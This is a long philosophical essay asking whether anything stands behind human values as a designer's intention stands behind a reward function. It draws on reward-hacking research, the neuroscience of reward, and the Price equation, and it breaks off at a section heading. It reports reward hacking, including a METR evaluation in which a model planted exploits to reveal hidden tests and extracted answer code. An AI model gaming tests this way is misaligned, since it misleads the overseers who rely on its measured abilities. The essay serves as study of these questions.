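# Whether anything stands behind human values as a designer's intention stands behind a reward function

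## How does a designer's intention make reward hacking an error?

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts, a rule called the reward function gives it a numerical score, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes a system finds a way to score well that its designers did not want, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a cleaning robot might cover its dirt sensor and leave the floor dirty.

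Calling the robot's behaviour "hacking" implies an error, which arises because the score failed to capture what the designers meant. Some human behaviour could be described in the same way. People evolved a taste for sugar, which they satisfy with calorie-free sweeteners, and a sex drive, which they satisfy while using contraception. This would make them "misaligned" with whatever produced them. But it is much less clear what, if anything, plays the part of the designers' intention for the things people care about. The candidates include the brain's own reward signals, natural selection, a creator, and the judgement a person would reach with better information and more time. Philosophers and biologists have debated most of these independently of computing. Understanding exactly what the designer's intention does for the robot makes it clearer what any candidate would have to do for human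 values.

### What the score leaves out

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives an early and influential account of reward hacking. It describes cases where the objective a designer writes down has an easy solution that maximises it but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". For example, an office-cleaning robot rewarded for not seeing any messes may close its eyes, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans up may make more messes. If a designer notices that cleaning normally uses up bleach and rewards the robot for bleach consumed, the robot may pour the bleach down the drain.

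Nothing has broken in any of these cases. Amodei and colleagues say that, from the agent's point of view, exploiting a flaw in the reward function is "a valid strategy like any other for achieving reward". Someone who examined only the robot and its reward function would conclude that the robot was doing well. Its behavior is an error only when compared with what the designer wanted.

Researchers therefore distinguish the proxy reward, which training uses, from the true reward, which would express exactly what the designer wants and which nobody has written down in most projects. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a self-driving car, whose reward function would have to weigh arrival time, passenger comfort, traffic law and much else against one another. Even a designer who wrote this function would have trouble implementing it, because something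 physical, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the reward, and Amodei and colleagues point out that a capable enough agent could tamper with it.

The idea has changed little in ten years. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, describe the defect as a gap between "what was specified and what was meant". They find the same gap after training, when a user's task description leaves some of their intentions unspecified and the system does the easiest thing that fits the words.

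### A definition that works in both directions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered what they call the first formal definition. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. Its expected return, J(π), is the total reward an agent can expect to collect by following it, usually with later rewards counting for less. Take an environment, a set of policies and two reward functions. The two functions are hackable if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

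J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ raises the expected return on the first function and lowers it on the second. If the set contains no such pair of policies, the functions are unhackable.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, whose owner values each clean room at 1 point. A reward function that counts the attic and the bedroom but ignores the kitchen is imperfect but harmless, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on it but lower with the owner. A function that counts only the attic can do harm, because it scores cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen, which leaves the owner with one clean room when she could have had two.

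Harmless pairs like the first are rare. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set includes every possible policy, including those that choose partly at random, two reward functions are unhackable only when they rank all policies alike or when one of them ranks no policy above any other. The reason lies in how expected return works. It is a weighted sum: how often a policy takes each action in each situation, multiplied by the reward for doing so. When two such sums have different weights, some shift in those frequencies will usually push one up and the other down, and the full set of policies is rich enough to contain the shift. (With a finite set of policies, at least one more interesting unhackable pair always exists.)

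Nearly any way of scoring behaviour is therefore hackable, because one can find another on which its high scorers do badly. A woman who devotes her life to chess does poorly on a function that counts kilometres walked, but nobody would call that a mistake on her part. A verdict of error therefore needs more than a high score on one function and a low score on another.

In a smaller example, a robot works in one room and earns reward according to a dirt sensor, which reads 10 when it detects no dirt. The robot can follow either of two policies.

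| Policy | Sensor score | Actual cleanliness |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 8 | 8 |
| Cover the sensor | 10 | 0 |

Switching from cleaning to covering raises the sensor score by 2 and lowers cleanliness by 8, so the two functions are hackable. The reverse switch also satisfies the definition, because it raises cleanliness by 8 and lowers the sensor score by 2. If the sensor score were the true reward and cleanliness the proxy, a robot that cleaned the room would be hacking.

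Skalse and colleagues note that the relation is symmetric and call this "counter-intuitive", since they set out to capture an idea that treats one reward as the proxy and the other as the true reward. One repair they consider is to look only at sequences of policies along which the proxy return keeps rising. This does not change which pairs are hackable, because the two policies that make a pair hackable already form such a sequence when ordered by increasing proxy return.

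They also define a one-sided relation, simplification, in which one function merges distinctions that the other draws but never reverses them. In the three-room house, paying 1 point for every room is a simplification of paying 1, 1.5 and 2. But the owner's preferences could match either the simpler function or the more detailed one. The formal relation is the same whether she cares a little more about the kitchen and the programmer left out the decimals, or she thinks all the rooms matter equally and the programmer invented them.

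So the label "true" has to come from outside the mathematics. In the room with the sensor, it comes from a designer who wanted the room clean. If the same robot were given to a technician who wanted to know how high the sensor can read, covering the sensor would be the right answer and cleaning the room an inferior one, even though every number in the table would be the same.

Laidlaw and colleagues object instead that the definition asks too much of a proxy. They also want to exclude cases like training a system on the true reward with its sign reversed. The true return will fall, but they doubt that this is reward hacking, because the reversed function was never a reasonable proxy. Their own definition adds a reference point called the base policy, which is an ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving. A proxy must correlate positively with the true reward over the situations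 and actions that the base policy produces. Hacking then occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues ran one of their tests in a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars help regulate a larger number of human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. Under ordinary driving, the two are correlated. When they trained the autonomous cars to maximize average speed with no further restraint, the cars learned to block the highway on-ramps. Traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps stood still, and the true return was about 25 times worse than under the base policy.

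The base policy partly breaks the symmetry between the two reward functions. Suppose the room robot's base policy is half-hearted cleaning that scores 5 on both cleanliness and the sensor. Training on the sensor leads to a cleanliness of 0, which is below 5 and so a hack. If we exchange the labels and train on cleanliness, the sensor score ends at 8, which is above 5 and so not a hack. The two functions are therefore no longer interchangeable. But under the exchanged labels, covering the sensor earns 10 points of what is now the true reward, and the definition gives no reason to object. The base policy supplies a threshold and a check on whether the proxy was ever sensible. Somebody still has to decide which function is the true reward and which is the proxy, and Laidlaw and colleagues do so by taking the true reward to be the one underlying the designer's intent.

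Another of their experiments shows that even a function called the "true reward" may not be the final standard. They trained a language model with rewards learned from human preferences, using a small reward model as the proxy and a larger, more robust one as the true reward. They chose not to train directly on the larger one because they had found that it too "could be hacked with enough optimization pressure". That remark makes sense only if the larger model can itself be judged against a further standard, presumably what people want from the language model's answers. A reward function is "true" only relative to a proxy, and the series of standards ends with what somebody wants.

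### Eleven hours or 270

The choice of label can outweigh every other factor in a measurement. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR usually measures a model by its 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had run in the same test setup. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

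METR's standard method counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raises the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, which is so wide that it is almost uninformative. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

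The cheating attempts are the same events however METR scores them, so the log files can't settle whether a model that extracts the answer has done the task. METR settles this by its purpose in setting the tasks, which was to find out how much software work the model can do. Its definition of cheating covers exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows, instead of solving the task "within the expected evaluation constraints", where the expectations are METR's own.

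These tests measured a finished model and did not train it, so the score was not strictly a reward function. The case is instead an example of the gap that Belenky and colleagues describe between a user's words and the user's wishes. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, although METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can influence how often a model cheats. If so, some cheating that seems to go against the designer's intention may result from instructions that didn't make that intention clear.

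### Intentions that nobody had spelled out

Designers often find out what they meant when something goes wrong. Amodei and colleagues imagine a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room. Its designer could have added a penalty for broken vases if she had thought of it, but nobody can list everything a robot might damage, from walls to electrical sockets. They suggest that she should have asked for something closer to the task "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment". Laidlaw and colleagues similarly observe that designers usually imagine a certain range of behaviour and write a reward that captures the objective within it. A designer may not have thought about behaviour outside that range at all. If she never considered the vase, it is unclear in what sense she intended it to survive.

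A sceptic could answer that the designer formed the intention only when she heard the crash, and that "reward hacking" is just a name for results designers dislike. If so, the robot's case would differ much less from the human one than it seems to.

The sceptic is probably wrong about the vase. People's intentions routinely cover cases they never pictured. Someone who asks a neighbour to water the plants has ruled out watering them with bleach, even though she never thought of bleach. A rough test is to describe the case to the designer beforehand and ask whether it is what she wants. If she can answer at once from what she already wants, without having to make up her mind, then the later failure reveals an intention she already had.

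In other cases, the designer's intention is less clear. Skalse and colleagues mention an experiment in which Half-Cheetah, a simulated running creature, learned to cartwheel and outdid earlier results by so much that it broke the simulator. The designers may have wanted a running gait, or they may have wanted speed by any means. If nobody had a view, there was no intention to uncover, and anyone who then calls the cartwheel a hack or a triumph is making a decision.

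A designer's intention can be less definite than the phrase "true reward" suggests. The definition of Skalse and colleagues compares two policies at a time, so to find fault with the robot that covers its sensor, the designer need only rank a clean room above a dirty room with a covered sensor. The figures 8 and 0 matter only for their order, and she need not have any opinion about attics and kitchens. An intention can therefore be an incomplete ranking, and it supports a verdict of error where it is definite. The definition of Laidlaw and colleagues needs more, because a correlation requires numbers for everything the base policy does. Few people's wishes come in that form, so it seems fair to treat a complete true reward function as an idealisation of what designers have in mind.

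What the designer says after seeing the result doesn't settle what she intended either. If it did, she could never get exactly what she intended and regret it, yet this plainly happens. Her later reaction is good evidence of her earlier intention, but it can be misleading.

### What the intention has to supply

In the sensor and software-test cases, the designer's intention meets three conditions. Separating them is useful because a rival standard might meet only one or two. The conditions come from an analysis of these cases, not from a definition in the technical literature.

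The designer's wish for a clean room is independent of the robot's reward function, meaning she would have wanted the same thing even if she had written a different function. If "what she meant" were just another name for whatever the function rewards, no reward function could be wrong.

Her wish is also specific enough to settle new cases, such as the covered sensor. If she had wanted only that the robot "do well", her wish would still have been independent of the reward function, but any behaviour would have been consistent with it.

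The last condition, authority, requires that falling short of the standard counts as a mistake. Suppose a visitor to the office would like the robot to hum while it works. Her wish is definite and independent of the reward function, yet if the robot stays silent, no one has made a mistake. The designer's wish has authority that the visitor's lacks because, as Amodei and colleagues put it, formal rewards are "an attempt to capture the designer's informal intent". When that attempt fails, the mistake is the designer's, who wrote a rule that missed its purpose, and not the robot's, which did what its training favoured.

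The designer's intention determines only whether a behavior counts as an error. It does not make the designer's goal good, so a burglar who builds a lock-picking robot can object to reward hacking as legitimately as any other designer.

It is harder to find such a standard for human values, in the sense of what people care about for its own sake. Definite standards that are independent of those values are easy to find. One could score a life by the number of grandchildren or by hours of sleep, and many people would score badly. But these scales give no reason to regard a low score as a mistake, so they lack the authority that distinguishes the designer from the visitor. Standards drawn from a person's own deeper concerns may well have authority over her, but they are so close to the values they would correct that their independence is in doubt. Whether anything meets all three conditions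 is an open question, and the dispute over whether humans have safety problems like those of AI depends partly on the answer. It is also unclear what in a person corresponds to the reward function, which is what the standard would judge. The brain's signals of sweetness and pain and the person's considered values both have some claim to be its counterpart.

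## What in a human being corresponds to the reward function?

The cleaning robot's designer, reward function and learned behaviour are obvious, but their human counterparts are not, and people have matched them up in at least three ways. One candidate for the reward function is innate reward, the brain's built-in signals, such as sweetness or pain, that reinforce behaviour during a lifetime. Another is inclusive fitness, a measure of how far an organism spreads copies of its genes through its own offspring and its effect on relatives.

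| Comparison | In the designer's place | As the reward function | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution as designer | Natural selection | Innate reward | What a person learns to do |
| Evolution as training | Nothing | Inclusive fitness | Human motives |
| Reward as evidence | The person's own values | Innate reward | Her beliefs about what she values |

Two people who agree that humans are "misaligned" may therefore be making quite different claims.

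### A bird that cannot see the worm

Reinforcement learning theory takes the reward function as given. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked what would make one reward function better than another for an animal. They start from a fitness function F, which gives a score to a whole life, such as the number of offspring. The optimal reward function is then

r* = arg max (over r in R) of 𝔼[F(h)], where h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩ and M ∼ P.

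Here A is a learner with all its limitations, and R is the set of reward functions it could have. For each r in R, we draw an environment M from P, the range of environments the learner might be born into. The learner lives there, guided by r, and its life history is h. F scores that history, but the learner receives only r. The reward function with the highest average score is r*.

r* is not always fitness itself (for example, 1 point for each child and nothing for anything else), because rewarding only fitness can work badly. Singh, Lewis and colleagues showed this in a 2010 follow-up, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. They simulated a bird that lived for 10,000 steps on a 3-by-3 grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, another appeared at random at the end of one of the other two. The bird could see a worm only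 when standing on the same square. Fitness was the number of worms eaten.

One version of the bird received reward only for eating, so its reward was a direct copy of fitness. Other versions could also receive a bonus for doing something they hadn't done lately. If the bird repeated an action in a given spot c steps after last taking it there, the bonus was 1 − 1/c, multiplied by a weight.

Averaged over 200 environments, the bird with fitness as its reward ate 1.1 worms in its life. A bird that moved at random ate 60.5. The best reward that Singh and colleagues found gave eating a weight of 0.147 and novelty a weight of 0.989, and the bird with that reward ate 408.7.

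Fitness failed as a reward because the bird's planning was limited. Its model recorded where it had found food before but not which corridors it had just emptied. The bird rewarded for fitness therefore expected worms where there were none and got stuck, while a novelty bonus kept the other bird moving through all three corridors. Under the best reward function, repeating an action after ten steps earned about 0.89, six times the reward for eating. Someone who read only that function might take exploring to be the bird's main goal and eating a minor one, although Singh and colleagues chose the function solely by how many worms the bird ate.

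Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, varied the limitation directly by letting the bird see the worm but restricting how many steps ahead it could plan. No worm in this grid requires a plan longer than eight steps, and for a bird that could plan that far, no reward function improved on just counting worms. Birds with less foresight did better with a novelty bonus, which in some cases helped them as much as two extra steps of planning. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, the benefit of a separate reward disappears as an agent's limits do.

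Animals are very limited planners. A newborn can't work out which of its movements will affect the number of its grandchildren, but it can taste sweetness within seconds. Innate reward is good for such an animal because it differs from fitness. The difference therefore doesn't show that anything has gone wrong, although we assume a defect when the robot's reward function differs from what the designer wants.

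A reward function can still be faulty by this standard. In one of the 2009 simulations, a creature gained fitness only from food but could not eat while thirsty. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every function that beat the best reward based only on food included a penalty for thirst, even though water added nothing to fitness. But some functions made relief from thirst so rewarding that the creature didn't eat often enough. The optimal function also depends on P. For example, a taste for sugar may be an excellent reward where sweet things are ripe fruit but become a poor one when they include diet drinks.

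Singh and colleagues could make such judgments because they had written F themselves, but nobody wrote such a function for animals. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death* (2024) comes a little closer to nature by letting rewards evolve as simulated creatures are born and die. Too much food stopped the rewards from evolving, and rewards for less important foods were less stable than rewards for normal foods. If real selection behaves similarly, it may have tuned some innate rewards closely and left others nearly to chance. Even a closely tuned reward would have a designer behind it only if selection can aim at something, which is a separate question.

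### Fitness as the score

Another comparison, common in AI alignment, treats evolution by natural selection as the training procedure and leaves out innate reward. Its vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019). Training searches through possible systems for one that does well by some criterion, called the base objective. Sometimes it finds a system that itself searches through possible actions, using its own criterion. This second criterion is called the mesa-objective, from a Greek word for "below", and it need not match the first. In the human case, inclusive fitness is the base objective, and motives such as love for one's children are the mesa-objective.

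A couple who use contraception look like reward hackers if innate reward is the reward function, because they collect the reward without the offspring that made it useful. But if fitness is the reward function, they score badly, which reward hackers don't do. They are then more like a robot rewarded for clean floors that trained in a building where every clean floor was white, learned to seek out white floors, and earns nothing in a building where the floors are brown.

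The comparison also lacks a counterpart to the designer. People choose an AI system's base objective with a task in mind, and they may decide that they chose it badly. Human motives can depart from inclusive fitness, but nobody chose fitness for a purpose, so there is no intention it could fail to match.

It also skips the years of learning from innate reward that come between a person's genes and her adult motives. Selection acts on genes, which do not specify those motives. The remaining comparison starts with that learning.

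### Ant larvae and disgust

The person herself can also take the designer's place. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, begin with the experience of wanting something, trying it and being disappointed. People then say that they *thought* they wanted it, as if they had held a false belief about their own values. But beliefs need evidence, and no one can work out what to value from facts about the outside world. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the brain's reward signals are the evidence.

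Their example is escamoles, a Mexican dish. Someone tries it, enjoys the taste and concludes that escamoles are good. Then she hears that they are ant larvae, pictures them squirming, feels disgusted and lowers her estimate of how good they are. Next she hears that they are very healthy. She already believes that she values health, so her estimate rises again without any new reward signal. Finally, she reflects that she has an automatic aversion to putting insects in her mouth and would have felt disgusted whatever her values were. The disgust is therefore weak evidence about her values, so she partly reverses the downgrade.

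Statisticians call the last step explaining away. Suppose she first thinks there is a 20% chance that the dish conflicts with her values. If disgust is 90% likely when there is a conflict and 10% likely when there isn't, feeling disgusted raises her estimate to 69%. Now suppose the aversion makes disgust 95% likely when there is a conflict and 90% likely when there isn't. The same feeling then raises her estimate only to 21%.

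On this account, innate reward indicates what a person values roughly as the robot's dirt sensor indicates whether a room is clean. Both are usually right but can be wrong. However, the room's cleanliness doesn't depend on the sensor's reading, and it is less clear what values are apart from the reward signals.

In a later essay, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell compare values to a fictional character. Harry Potter does not physically exist, but readers can learn about him because the books and films portray him consistently. Similarly, a person's values are real to the extent that a single consistent valuation compactly summarises many of her reward signals. This view also distinguishes a change in values from a discovery about them. Pregnancy and ageing change a person's values because they alter the signals over long periods. A woman who thinks she wants power,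 and then finds that she is too squeamish to crush people for it, has discovered what her values already were. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the signals might not fit any compact summary, in which case a sceptic about values would be right.

On this theory, values are only partly independent of reward. A single pang of disgust can be an error if it conflicts with the pattern in a person's other reward signals, but the pattern as a whole cannot be wrong, because values are defined as whatever summarises it best. A designer, by contrast, can reject her entire reward function and start again.

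The summary isn't always unique either. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but rats deprived of salt come to like it. In the discussion of the Harry Potter essay, one commenter argued that the rats had valued a stable body all along, even though their response to salt had reversed. The reply was that whichever description compresses the signals better is the true one. This test settles the question in principle, but few people could apply it to themselves.

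A more serious objection concerns a person who loses all the signals, so that she feels neither excitement nor disgust, and then receives a device that lets her program them. She could restore her old pleasure in solving problems or create a new pleasure in counting bricks. Whatever she chooses, the resulting signals can't be evidence of her values, because she programmed them herself. Yet she would presumably have reasons for her choice, and those reasons look like values.

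A defender can answer by comparing the case to a messaging company that keeps its users' messages in a database and stores copies elsewhere for speed. If the database fails, engineers restore it from the copies, but the database is still the authoritative record in normal operation. Similarly, the person with the device still remembers what she valued and can restore her rewards from those memories.

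This account handles the extreme case better than the mild ones. People often adjust their own rewards, for instance by playing music while they exercise so that they come to enjoy exercising. They are using their values to shape their rewards, in ordinary life and with nothing to restore. Their later enjoyment is weak evidence that they value exercise, since they arranged to enjoy it. The values that led them to do so must have had some other support.

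### Wanting without liking

Neuroscientists have found at least two kinds of reward signal, but Wentworth and Lorell also write as if there were only one. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews the evidence that "liking", the pleasure of a reward, and "wanting", the pull towards it, depend on different brain processes. Wanting depends on dopamine, a chemical many people still associate with pleasure.

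Much of the early evidence came from rats, which lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, as human infants do. After researchers destroyed 98–99% of the dopamine in two regions of the rats' brains, the rats never again ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. But they still showed the usual signs of enjoyment when researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths. When researchers instead stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued and ate more food without showing more enjoyment.

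A rat's facial expressions are only indirect evidence of its pleasure, but human studies have found similar results. Suppressing dopamine reduces how much people report wanting a reward without reducing how much they like it. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about getting them.

Robinson and Berridge describe a study in which cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an infusion. On one day, the first button delivered saline and the second a dose of cocaine so low that the users reported no pleasure and the researchers could detect no effect on the heart. The users said that both buttons delivered placebo and that they were sampling them equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. Opioid users in a similar study worked for a tiny dose of morphine that they called a placebo,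 but did not work for an actual placebo.

This is a problem for the idea that people learn their values from reward. The diner can explain away her disgust because she notices it, but the cocaine users didn't know about the signal that reinforced their behaviour, so they could neither discount it nor treat it as evidence of what they valued.

Researchers disagree about how often wanting and liking diverge outside laboratories and addiction. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, published in 2025, says that wanting normally works by influencing reward value, and that the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine. If so, people will usually want what they enjoy, and can usually learn from either the desire or the enjoyment. But Robinson and Berridge also cite an experiment on ordinary adults in which happy or angry faces, flashed too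 briefly to notice, changed how much people wanted a drink. Unnoticed influences on wanting are apparently not confined to drug users, although this experiment doesn't show that wanting and liking diverged.

### Has a drug hacked the reward system?

Wentworth and Lorell treat a drug rush as faulty data. When half of a television screen turns blue, viewers blame the television and don't conclude that the object on the screen has turned into a blue square. Similarly, a person who feels a rush should conclude that the drug has interfered with her rewards and that her values haven't changed. Many people would say that the drug has hacked her reward system.

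The physiological part of that claim is literally true for some people. According to Robinson and Berridge's theory, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system of vulnerable people over-react to the drug and to anything associated with it. This sensitisation can last for years after the person stops. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, a review from January 2026, restates the theory and considers whether it extends to opioids. But Robinson and Berridge cite a figure of 25–40% for how many people who try heroin become addicted, and suggest that many of the others never develop strong sensitisation.

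Direct brain stimulation is an even clearer case of interference. Singh and colleagues note in their 2010 paper that animals will work enthusiastically for electrical stimulation of the brain even when they haven't been deprived of anything. The current bypasses food, water and everything else that the reward signal normally tracks, much as a robot might tamper with the circuit that computes its reward. Given the results on dopamine, the animals' eagerness shows that they want the stimulation, but not necessarily that they enjoy it.

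Reward hacking, though, requires a high score. If the score is pleasure, addiction need not bring one, because wanting can grow while liking stays the same or declines. The robot that covers its sensor gets its 10 points, but the addicted person may be more like a robot with a fault that keeps sending it back to the sensor, whatever the reading.

Behaviour must also defeat an intention to count as hacking. Someone who sincerely wants to quit has such an intention herself, so she can say that the drug works against what she cares about. But a commenter on the Harry Potter essay pointed out that some users say they value the drug and think it's awesome. Their brains may have changed in the same way as hers. If they mean it, it is hard to see what intention the drug has defeated, unless we appeal to natural selection or to values they would have after more thought.

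The same commenter suspects that calling a reward "faulty" often expresses disapproval rather than reporting a discovery. People disown an urge when they dislike the idea of themselves pursuing it. For example, an allergy pill might make someone increasingly tired. At first she blames the pill for interfering with her work, but later she gives up, decides she just wants to sleep and goes to bed. The pill affects her in the same way throughout, but she comes to see the wish to sleep as her own.

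The commenter is right that physiology alone doesn't determine which urges belong to a person, but the label isn't arbitrary. A woman who has tried to quit for ten years and regrets every relapse has better grounds for disowning her craving than someone who disowns it only when her parents visit. Those grounds come from the other things she cares about, not from the reward signal or any measurement of dopamine.

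### Which one departed?

Some of what a person cares about may not appear in her rewards. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, imagines Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Her feelings and conscious opinions are now secular, but when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?", and she still divides Shabbat from the rest of the week. These distinctions affect what she does, since asking "spicy or not?" instead might have led to a different meal. Aronowitz concludes that Masha still values parts of her former life, and that looking only at the rewards and expected rewards in her head would not reveal those values. One could reply that this is merely a habit, but the case still shows that a record of a person's rewards could miss much of how she evaluates things.

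Another argument, from AI alignment research, is that reward shapes how a person thinks, but the resulting person need not care about reward. Most people care about their families, their work and much else that reward once helped them to value, and would not give these up for a device that produced the reward signal directly. On this view, human values are themselves a failure of alignment with the brain's reward system, one that has occurred in billions of people.

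A person on hunger strike keeps refusing food for the sake of a cause, even though hunger is a severe punishment. We can say either that her hunger fails to reflect what she values or that her values have drifted from what her brain rewards, and both descriptions fit.

For the room robot, the designer's wish settled which of two scores was the true one, and the hunger striker's values play a similar role. She has a reason to discount a feeling if she learns that it comes from an automatic reaction with no bearing on anything she cares about. But learning that her brain's reward system scores her conduct badly gives her no comparable reason to give up the cause, since she already knew that it hurt. So a person's values plausibly stand behind her innate rewards, although they grew partly out of those rewards and are less independent of them than a designer's wishes are of the code.

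A person's values stand behind her hunger, but they cannot stand behind themselves. If someone asks whether she is right to care about a cause at all, pointing out that she does care about it doesn't answer the question. Either something further stands behind her values, or nothing does.

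## Does natural selection aim at anything?

Natural selection is probably the most popular candidate. It is the process by which inherited traits spread when the creatures that have them leave more offspring, and it produced the brains we value things with. People often describe its results in the language of design, saying that a sweet tooth is "for" finding ripe fruit, or that someone who drinks diet cola has fooled her genes. Taken literally, this would put selection in the place of the cleaning robot's designer.

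Selection passes the test of independence fairly easily. A person's values can change how many copies of her genes reach the next generation, since someone who wants no children will usually have fewer, but they don't change how a biologist would count the copies. The test of content is harder to pass. The designer wanted a clean floor, which is definite enough for us to say that covering the sensor doesn't achieve it. For selection to play the same part, there has to be an answer to what it selects for.

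### An equation without a target

In 1970 George Price, an American working on population genetics in London, published an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz).

Suppose the trait, z, is plant height. A plant's fitness, w, is the number of offspring it leaves, and w̄ is the average fitness. Δz̄ is the change in average height from parents to offspring. The covariance, Cov(w, z), represents selection. It is positive if taller plants tend to leave more offspring and negative if they tend to leave fewer. Δz is the difference between a parent's height and the average height of its offspring, and E(w Δz) averages this difference over all parents, giving more weight to those with more offspring. This transmission term covers everything that makes offspring differ from their parents, such as mutation or poorer soil.

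For example, suppose two plants are 10 cm tall and leave one offspring each, and two are 20 cm tall and leave three each. Average fitness is 2, average height is 15 cm and the covariance is 5. If offspring match their parents exactly, average height rises by 5/2, to 17.5 cm. If every offspring is 2 cm shorter than its parent, the transmission term is −4, and average height rises by only (5 − 4)/2, or 0.5 cm.

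Price's equation follows from the definition of an average. The offspring's average height is E[w(z + Δz)]/w̄. Subtracting z̄ and multiplying by w̄ leaves the covariance, E(wz) − w̄z̄, plus the transmission term. The derivation uses no biology, so the equation holds for any measurable trait, including traits that make no difference to survival. It also holds for a population that is going extinct. The equation contains no score and no instruction to maximise one, whereas the formula for the best reward function for an animal contained both, and the researchers wrote the score.

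If we let z be fitness itself, selection seems to have a target, but average fitness can still fall. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, which is never negative, so the selection term alone can't lower average fitness. R. A. Fisher proved a related result in 1930 and called it the fundamental theorem of natural selection. The transmission term can lower average fitness, however, because an offspring can be less fit than its parent simply by having different neighbours.

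Suppose that animals meet in random pairs. Two cooperators leave 3 offspring each, and two defectors leave 1 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector leaves 5 and the cooperator leaves none. Offspring behave like their parents. If a fraction p of the population cooperates, cooperators leave 3p offspring on average and defectors leave 1 + 4p. Defectors always leave more offspring, by 1 + p on average, so they spread. As they do, average fitness, which is 1 + 3p − p², falls from 3 when everyone cooperates to 1 when nobody does.

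If half the animals cooperate at first, average fitness is 2.25. A generation later only a third cooperate, and the average is 1.89. The selection term alone would have raised average fitness by 0.25, but the transmission term lowered it by 0.61, because animals of both types now meet more defectors. Something similar probably happened with trees. A bush that grows a trunk takes light from its neighbours, so trunks spread. Once every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another and put energy into wood that could have gone into fruit.

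If average fitness were the target, selection would sometimes move a population steadily away from it. Another candidate is relative fitness, which is an individual's fitness divided by the population's average. Defectors have higher relative fitness than cooperators, but the average of relative fitness is always exactly 1, so no population can raise it.

Selection for number and selection for share also favour different behaviour. An animal that leaves 2 offspring when its rivals each leave 1 gains a larger share of the next generation than an animal that leaves 3 when its rivals also leave 3. The forum post *Thoughts on Evo-Bio Math and Mesa-Optimization* proposes that share is the target specifically in sexually reproducing species, because selection within such a species is effectively unaffected by anything that increases a lineage's descendants without increasing its share. If so, what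 selection "aims at" depends on how the organisms reproduce.

### Genes, organisms and groups

Even within one species at one time, selection can benefit a stretch of DNA while harming some of the animals that carry it. A mouse normally passes each of its two versions of a gene to half its young. Some male house mice carry a stretch of DNA, called the t haplotype, that disables sperm that lack it and so reaches 90% or more of their offspring. Males with two copies are sterile or die before birth.

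Suppose that carrying one copy of the t haplotype reduces the number of pups a male mouse fathers from 10 to 8. About 7 of the 8 will inherit it, whereas an ordinary version of the same stretch of DNA in a healthy male reaches only 5 of 10. The t haplotype can therefore spread while it is rare, even though it harms the males that carry it. Genes elsewhere in the same mouse reach fewer pups without being passed on at a higher rate, so selection also favours genes that suppress the t haplotype's advantage. What the mouse's reproductive system was selected for depends on which of its genes we follow.

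Matters become more complicated when the cooperators and defectors from the earlier example live in two groups of 100 that do not mix while they breed.

| | Cooperators | Defectors | Share cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, parents | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Group A, offspring | 243 | 46 | 84% |
| Group B, parents | 10 | 90 | 10% |
| Group B, offspring | 3 | 126 | 2% |
| Both groups, parents | 100 | 100 | 50% |
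| Both groups, offspring | 246 | 172 | 59% |

Cooperators became a smaller share of each group but a larger share of the total population, because the more cooperative group grew much faster. (If the groups never mix, defectors eventually take over both.) Someone could count correctly and conclude that selection favoured defection, by comparing individuals within each group, or cooperation, by comparing the groups.

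In *Levels of Selection Are Artefacts of Different Fitness Temporal Measures*, Bourrat argues that the selection of individuals and the selection of collectives are one process. He says that if we measure the fitness of both in the same environment and over the same period, the selection of collectives is a by-product of selection among individuals. His opponents think that selection can act at two or more distinct levels. Neither view gives selection a single target, because the levels are either different ways of describing the same births and deaths, as Bourrat thinks, or separate processes that may favor different traits at once.

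### A coin machine in Panama

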